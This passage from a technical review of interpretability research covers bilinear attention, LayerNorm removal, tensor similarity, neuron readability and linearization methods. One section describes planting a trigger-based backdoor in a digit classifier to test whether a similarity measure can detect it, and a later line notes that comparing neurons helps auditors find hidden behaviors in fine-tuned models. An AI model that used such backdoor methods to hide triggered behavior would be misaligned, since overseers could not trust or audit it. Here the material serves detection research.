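(q·k)(q′·k′) = (q ⊗ q′)·(k ⊗ k′)

Here q ⊗ q′ lists all d² products of an entry of q with an entry of q′. The full matrix of attention weights therefore has rank at most d², whereas a softmax matrix can have rank as high as the number of tokens. For a head size of 128, the limit is 16,384, so it matters only for texts with more tokens than that. The limit applies only before the causal mask, which hides later positions and can raise the rank.

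The same identity can reduce computation. A head normally compares every pair of positions, which takes about n²d multiplications for n tokens. With bilinear attention, it can first combine all the keys and values into one table of size d² × d and then apply each query to that table, which takes about nd³. The second method takes fewer multiplications when n is greater than d². Logan Riggs, a co-author of Nissen Gonzalez, mistakenly puts this threshold at 1,600 tokens for a head size of 128; the formula gives about 16,000. At a million tokens, the second method would take about one-sixtieth as many multiplications. The table has about 2 million entries per head, so the method may need more memory.

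### Training runs at about 500 million parameters

Riggs also tested how much bilinear attention hurts performance by comparing how much data four language models needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The models had about 500 million parameters each and were trained on FineWeb. They covered every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention.

The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Bilinear attention did slightly worse than standard attention, and the model with both bilinear parts needed about 4 percent more batches than the standard one. This comparison slightly favors the bilinear-attention models, because their second set of queries and keys gave them about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, since it also uses two attention patterns per head, but it did far worse than expected, possibly because of a bug or poor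 settings.

Time is harder to compare because softmax attention has a heavily optimized GPU kernel and bilinear attention does not, so softmax ran much faster. Riggs adjusted for this by assuming both take the same time per step. Given all these uncertainties, Riggs's personal estimate is that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax.

At the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because other people had tuned the training code for softmax models of exactly that size. Another possible explanation is that the bilinear variants improve with scale. With single runs at two sizes, we can't tell which explanation is right.

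These models also still use normalization. Riggs kept RMSNorm and normalized the queries and keys as well. The latter limits how large each score can get, which may matter a great deal for an attention head with no softmax. Zimerman and colleagues could not train 32-layer models with an earlier design that, like bilinear attention, did not make the attention weights sum to one. They suggest that this made training unstable.

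### How the polynomial grows with depth

If every part of a network is a polynomial, so is the network. Its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. Suppose a first bilinear layer computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. A second layer can multiply these to get x₁x₂x₃x₄, so two layers have degree 4, and each further layer doubles the degree:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Table entries per output at width 512 |
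|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 262,144 |
| 2 | 4 | 69 billion |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 12 | 4,096 | a number with about 11,000 digits |

Bilinear attention makes the polynomial degree grow faster. A block with a bilinear attention layer and a bilinear MLP layer multiplies the degree by 5 and then by 2, so 12 such blocks have a degree of a trillion.

The residual stream adds terms of lower degree. If the first layer turns x into x + B(x), the second layer combines x with x, x with B(x), and B(x) with B(x), which gives products of two, three and four inputs. The high-degree terms aren't necessarily important. In the three-layer house-number classifier, for example, the first two layers were almost linear.

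The eigendecomposition of a single layer does not address any of this, because it cannot show whether later layers use or cancel an output.

### Ranking directions across layers

The full table is enormous, but the network's own weights are a compact description of it, and some properties of the table can be computed from them one layer at a time. Dooms and colleagues use this to rank the hidden directions between layers by their importance to the network as a whole. Their method has three steps:

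1. **Orthogonalize**, from the input upwards. The algorithm flattens each layer's table into a matrix and splits it into two factors. One has perpendicular rows of length one and stays in the layer. The other moves into both inputs of the next layer. The network's output doesn't change, but the earlier layers no longer stretch some directions more than others.
2. **Diagonalize**, from the output downwards. For each connection between layers, the algorithm computes a matrix G from the layer above and that layer's own G. For a hidden direction u of length one, uᵀGu is the part of the full table's squared norm that passes through u. The eigenvectors of G are the ranked directions.
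3. **Truncate.** The algorithm drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

On the house-number classifier, Dooms and colleagues compared this ranking with an ordinary singular value decomposition of each layer alone. The network is 256 wide, and the table shows how many dimensions are effectively in use at each point:

| Position in the network | Each layer alone | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
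| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The layers look complicated when analyzed one at a time, but most of that complexity has little effect on the network's overall function. This is a good reason to analyze them together.

Dooms and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from truncation. The relative error in the full table stays below ε if each connection loses at most ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its squared norm, where L is the number of layers. For an error of 10 percent, that limit is about 0.07 percent with three layers and about 0.0001 percent with 12, so the guarantee soon becomes too strict to be useful. The bound applies to the error in the table, not to the increase in the model's loss, which they leave to future work.

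Running time grows with the fourth power of the width, while memory use grows with the third power, as does the size of a single layer's full table. Dooms and colleagues find that memory still runs out first.

These stacked networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, at depths from one to four layers. At four layers, the bilinear network reached 86.5 percent and the ReLU network 88.0 percent.

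A circuit can be hard to read even when the list of directions is short. The directions are perpendicular, so they can blend overlapping features, just as the eigenvectors of a single layer can. Each direction may also connect to many directions in the next layer. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

### Comparing whole networks

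The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, published in May 2026, uses a similar recursion to compare two networks. It is the cosine similarity between their full tables. For networks A and B made of bilinear layers, the calculation starts with the identity matrix as G and updates it at each layer:

G ← P_A [(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)] P_Bᵀ

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the dot product of the two full tables, up to a constant. Normalizing this as in cosine similarity, using the same quantity for A with itself and B with itself, gives a score between −1 and 1. The largest matrix in the computation has one row and one column per hidden unit.

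For example, a hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂, and so does one with the two vectors swapped. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0 if we compare w with w and v with v, but their tensor similarity is 1 because the first product in the formula is 0 and the second is 1.

The central guarantee is that the score is 1 exactly when one network's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. Testing a sample of inputs can't prove that this relationship holds for every input. Because the score doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, two language models with a score of 1 could still differ in how confident they are.

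For deep networks, a similarity score of 1 proves that two networks match up to scale, but a low score doesn't prove that they compute different functions. This is because the recursion symmetrizes each layer separately, since symmetrizing the full table would require writing it out. For example, one network might compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ and then multiply them, while another computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ and multiplies those. Both output x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers have no interactions in common.

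Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger activates. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on house-number digits, then continued training with 10 percent of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labelled as 9. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, while test accuracy on normal images stayed at 81 percent. The table shows how sharply each measure separated the versions saved before and after the backdoor was added, with 0 meaning no separation.

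| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices compared directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did best among the measures that don't require knowing the trigger, and looking at one output at a time showed where the change was. But the test needs a clean version of the same network for comparison, and harmless training also changes a network. In another experiment, the output for 9 changed just as visibly when Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues added the digit 9 to the training data. A researcher can tell from the score that something about 9 has changed, but still has to work out what. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detection more thoroughly than they identify the components responsible.

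The language-model test has the same gap. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile and compared 101 versions saved during training. Other measures mostly separated the earliest versions from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them, but the paper doesn't identify what the model learned in each one.

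The measure is also limited because it doesn't account for how realistic an input is. In its main form, it corresponds to comparing outputs on random Gaussian inputs. This helps with backdoors, since triggers are unusual by design. But for a language model, differences on meaningless strings count as much as differences on English.

In tests with one-layer networks, the score correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine kinds of input. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, which had one input fixed at −10, so many weights had no effect on the answer. Real text might resemble this exception, because it covers only a small part of the space of possible inputs. The formula allows other weightings, including one based on real data, but the score would then not depend on the weights alone.

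### Models with all three changes

No published language model seems to combine bilinear MLPs, bilinear attention and no normalization. The closest ones each lack something:

| Model | Parameters | MLP | Attention | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, one block | 22 million | Bilinear | Softmax | None |
| Riggs | About 500 million | Bilinear | Bilinear | RMSNorm, normalized queries and keys |
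| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | 2.9 million | None | Bilinear | One divisor per sequence |
| Zimerman and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Approximated GELU | Powers with approximated division | Approximated LayerNorm |

The model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is very close to being free of normalization. Its only normalizer divides the final vectors of the whole sequence by a single number, the root mean square of the vector at the first position. That position can attend only to itself, so the number depends only on which token comes first. The house-number classifier of Dooms and colleagues is even closer, since it divides by an average that folds into the weights after training, but it has no attention.

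Combining all three changes could be harder than making each one separately. Doubling every vector in a sequence makes a bilinear layer's output four times as large and bilinear attention's output 32 times as large. Softmax attention weights, by contrast, would still sum to one. A model made entirely of products therefore needs normalization more than GPT-2 did to correct errors of scale. For this reason, Riggs doubts that the success in fine-tuning LayerNorm out of GPT-2 will carry over to models with bilinear or SwiGLU layers.

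Such a model would also be hard to understand once trained. Riggs, who has worked on polynomial transformers for some time, reports that reverse-engineering even a simple language task in one is still very hard, and that a model the size of GPT-2 Small is not yet feasible to reverse-engineer.

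## Whether the replacements can reach production-size models

The largest bilinear and LN-free language models have between one and two billion parameters, while the largest current models have trillions.

| Change | Largest model | Who | Date | Loss gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear MLPs from scratch | About 500 million parameters | Riggs | By 2026 | Close to zero |
| SwiGLU converted to bilinear | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Pearce and colleagues | 2024 | 0.05 |
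| LayerNorm removed by fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Baroni and colleagues | 2025 | 0.025 |
| RMSNorm tapered out in pretraining | TinyStories model, 30 million | Kanavalau and colleagues | 2026 | 0.009 with the final normalizer, 0.010 without |

The gaps were measured on different datasets and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Of the two models in the table whose normalizers were removed, only the small TinyStories model originally used RMSNorm, the normalizer that Llama and Qwen use. Baroni and colleagues chose GPT-2 because many interpretability researchers study it, and left more recent models to future work.

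### How much data a larger model would need

Baroni and colleagues argue that removal should be feasible in larger models because the fine-tuning data it needs grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Their runs took between 300 and 800 steps. If every step covers about half a million tokens, as in GPT-2 Small, the totals are:

| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
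| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 300 | 150 million |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 500 | 250 million |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 600 | 300 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 800 | 400 million |

The power law that best fits these points has an exponent of about 0.38, so doubling the parameters raises the amount of data needed by about 30 percent. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it predicts about 3,400 steps, or 1.7 billion tokens. If that model had been pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, this would add less than 0.02 percent to its training data.

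Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 7 × 10²⁰ operations for this run. An H100 GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 500 hours, compared with two and a half hours for GPT-2 XL on the same assumptions. The larger model would not fit on one GPU, though. Baroni and colleagues updated every weight, which takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter with a standard optimizer, or 1.1 terabytes for the larger model. They suggest trying methods that train only a small number of parameters, which would need much less memory.

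These estimates depend on the power law, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Baroni and colleagues chose the number of steps, and they say that some of the gaps between removals could be shorter. The step count also depends largely on the number of blocks, because they removed the normalizers one at a time. A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 blocks. With the same gaps as in GPT-2 XL, removal would end after about 1,250 steps, or 0.6 billion tokens, which is about a third of what the power law predicts from the same four runs.

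The schedule also affects the number of tokens used more than model size does, at least in this range. On GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues used about 150 million tokens, while Heimersheim typically used about 500 million. Somani used 1.3 billion on a model of similar size with different attention and MLP functions, and spent nearly a third of the steps on further training after the last removal. Token counts for models of roughly this size therefore vary more than they do between GPT-2 Small and XL.

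These totals exclude failed runs and the search for working settings, which Baroni and colleagues say required a lot of compute for the two larger models. More worryingly, their method needed the auxiliary loss to work on any model larger than GPT-2 Small. A 70-billion-parameter model may need another addition that nobody has thought of yet, and a curve fitted to the successful runs can't show whether it will.

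Tapering during pretraining avoids the separate fine-tuning run, but it puts the pretraining run at risk. The pretraining run took 15.4 hours on one H100 for the 30-million-parameter model, so Kanavalau and colleagues could repeat it with six random seeds, but developers usually can't repeat the pretraining run of a production model.

### What differs in current models

Despite their small size, the TinyStories models are closer in architecture to Llama than GPT-2 is. They have RMSNorm, SwiGLU layers and rotary position encodings, which mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys. Their success partly answers Riggs's doubts about fine-tuning normalization out of models with gated MLPs, which can amplify errors of scale more than GPT-2's MLPs do. This amplification is evidently manageable in eight layers when normalization is tapered off gradually, but in an 80-layer model the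 errors could compound across many more layers.

Some current models, including Qwen3, also normalize the queries and keys inside each attention head. An analyst might leave these normalizers in place, because they affect only the attention pattern, which a softmax already makes nonlinear and which many analyses take as given.

Extreme activations are harder to avoid. With a fixed divisor, huge entries like those in the Llama-style models that Sun and colleagues trained would reach the next layer at full size. GPT-2 stopped producing its long first vector during fine-tuning, and a larger model might do the same. However, Kanavalau and colleagues say their experiments don't test outliers on the scale of those in modern language models.

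Many production models are mixtures of experts, in which each block has many small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. Bilinear experts would each have an exact interaction table, but the router's choice is not a polynomial. In a layer with 128 experts, an analyst needs only 128 tables, because the chosen experts' outputs add up. Tracing a path through several layers is harder, because a router that picks 8 of the 128 has about 1.4 trillion possible sets in each layer. Riggs accepts that routing breaks the exact description of the whole network but thinks most of the benefits survive. Removing normalization would also affect the router. If the router is linear, as is typical, a token vector of twice the usual length would get the same experts in the same order, but with more lopsided weights.

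A longer context is more likely to contain a rare failure. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Kanavalau and colleagues trained on 512. Three of the 10,000 passages from The Pile broke the LN-free GPT-2 XL. If a model failed at the same rate per token, about 3 percent of 100,000-token contexts would contain a failure. In the Go example, the tokens after the failure were also wrong.

Production models also go through post-training, which GPT-2 never had. In this stage, developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on web text to remove its normalizers could undo some of that training. A developer could remove the normalizers before post-training, but post-training would then have to stay stable without them. Kanavalau and colleagues studied the fixed-target penalty only with the ordinary prediction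 loss and warn that other objectives may interact with it differently.

### What a developer would gain

Interpretability aside, the main attraction of replacing a normalizer with a fixed scaling is speed, because the scaling can be folded into the next layer and the model has fewer operations to run. Kanavalau and colleagues measured the effect on their 30-million-parameter model with the final RMSNorm still in place. For a single text with a 128-token prompt, generation rose from 336 to 397 tokens per second, a 1.18-fold speedup. With four texts at a time, the speedup was 1.15-fold. Most of the gain came from no longer computing a scale for each token, since the model was already 1.10 to 1.14 times as fast without folding.

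A large model would probably speed up less. At 336 tokens per second, the small model takes about 3 milliseconds per token. An H100 can read the model's roughly 60 megabytes of weights from memory in about 0.02 milliseconds, so nearly all of the time must go to starting many small operations, and removing some of them helps a lot. In a model with billions of parameters, reading and multiplying the weights takes up much more of the time, and optimized serving software already merges many small steps. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that the speedup may differ with model size and software.

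The developer has to weigh the speedup against the loss gap and the cost of retuning. For GPT-2 XL the gap was 0.025 nats, half of what Heimersheim thought a developer would refuse to accept. I expect most developers would look for a speedup elsewhere first.

Bilinear layers have even less commercial benefit. SwiGLU is at least as accurate for the same data, and fused kernels remove most of its extra running time. Riggs conservatively estimates that a transformer with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention is 90 percent as efficient as a standard one, which would raise a $100 million training budget to about $111 million. Bilinear attention also needs its own optimized kernels. During generation, it would store two keys and a value for every earlier token instead of one key and a value, which increases the memory used for those tokens by half unless the model switches to the summary table described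 earlier. A developer would accept these drawbacks only to understand the model, and so far researchers understand only tiny models well.

### The case for staying small

Riggs doesn't think converting frontier models is the main point. In Riggs's view, fully reverse-engineering even a small model would show how data and architecture produce particular algorithms, and would give developers more control over how models generalize. Small models that people understand could also be useful themselves, for example to run an electric grid or find out how genes regulate each other. If safe AI is possible but more expensive, Riggs wants someone to have demonstrated that clearly.

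That demonstration does not exist yet, because even a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 Small is too hard for Riggs to interpret. A critic could take this as evidence against the whole approach, since the functions that researchers removed may not have been the main obstacle if the model is still so hard to understand without them. Riggs argues instead that anyone who cannot solve a task in the easier architecture is fundamentally confused about the task, and that it is better to be confused about an object that linear algebra can analyze exactly.

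I think this is a convincing reason to use bilinear models as a test bed. You can check a proposed explanation of a small bilinear model against its full table, which is impossible for a SwiGLU model. The architectures of production models are close to bilinear ones, since the MLPs in DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 differ by a single function. But the lessons may not all carry over, because a larger model may also rely on algorithms that small ones never learn.

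### Linearizing an unmodified model for one input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) gives exact linear descriptions of models up to Qwen 3 14B, about nine times the size of GPT-2 XL, without changing the models. Each input needs a new description, however.

The method works because each operation in these models can be written as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. For RMSNorm, A(x) contains the division by the scale. For attention, it contains the attention pattern, and for a gated MLP, the value of the gate. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes these terms at their values for that text, and computes the Jacobian, which gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding up the products gives the model's final vector, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

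Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the". A few singular vectors account for most of the matrices' effect. On the input side, these vectors correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to some with no clear relation to the text. On the output side, they correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

Unlike conversion, this doesn't increase the loss and needs no training. But the matrices are exact only at the input that produced them. For example, Swish at z = 2 is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid there gives the linear map 0.88z, which is correct at 2 but gives −1.76 at −2, where the true value is −0.24. The map is also wrong for small changes around 2, because its slope is 0.88 and the true slope there is 1.09.

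Exactness also doesn't settle which explanation is correct. Suppose a hidden unit computes x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives 2x₂, and freezing x₂ gives 3x₁. Both equal 6, but the first credits the whole output to x₂ and the second credits it to x₁. Golden freezes the gate in a gated MLP and the pattern in attention, so the matrices show what information the model passed on but not what opened the gate or directed the attention. An interaction matrix keeps x₁x₂ as a product, so neither input has to be frozen.

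The full calculation is also slow, taking about 10 seconds for 8 tokens in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B. At 10 seconds each, a million short prompts would take nearly four months on one GPU. An approximate version that finds only the largest singular vector for each token has handled texts of just over 400 tokens.

Golden presents the method as a complement to other tools and describes analyzing many such linear systems as difficult but tractable. Golden also used matrices from inside the network to insert a concept into unrelated text, which is some evidence that the matrices are useful beyond their own input. *TensorLens* likewise gives one operator for the whole transformer and reports richer representations than earlier methods that combine attention patterns across layers. Either method is more practical than a conversion for investigating a particular answer from an existing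 model. However, neither lets an auditor predict what the model would do on an untried prompt, and such predictions are the main reason to want an analysis based on weights.

### Whether ordinary neurons are already readable

The original motive for replacing the MLP was that its neurons seemed hard to read. Elhage and colleagues found few readable neurons in 2021, but if most are readable after all, there is less reason to replace the layer.

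*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, reports preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a SwiGLU layer adds opposite vectors to the residual stream when it is positive and when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs usually grow out of each other during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, superposition, the usual explanation for neurons with several meanings, would be largely unnecessary.

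*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the neurons of open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of its base version also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. This is close to what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted from tensor similarity,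 and it worked in models with ordinary MLPs.

Cammarata says the 90 percent figure depends on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, it doesn't measure the same thing as the 1.7 percent of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The closest comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same article, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that making sense of some of what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could have a different role in combination with another. Nanda also finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose,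 according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical follow-up, gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron.

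Zeroing most neurons still leaves a great many. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needs per token:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
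| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to preserve their overall loss, but the number of neurons needed still grows. A person could not read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction, although AI agents might be able to. The circuit behind a single behavior can also be much smaller than this set of neurons. inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens, but has not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

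The connections between neurons are the more serious problem for weight-based analysis. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even a perfect set of features has to connect through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. The features' directions therefore overlap, and the product of the weights can show a strong connection between two features that never occur together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

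Even with readable neurons or the replacements, an analyst would still have to run the model on data to find out which feature interactions matter. A bilinear layer's interaction table includes entries for pairs of features that never appear in the same text. Removing normalization would make those entries exact but no more relevant.
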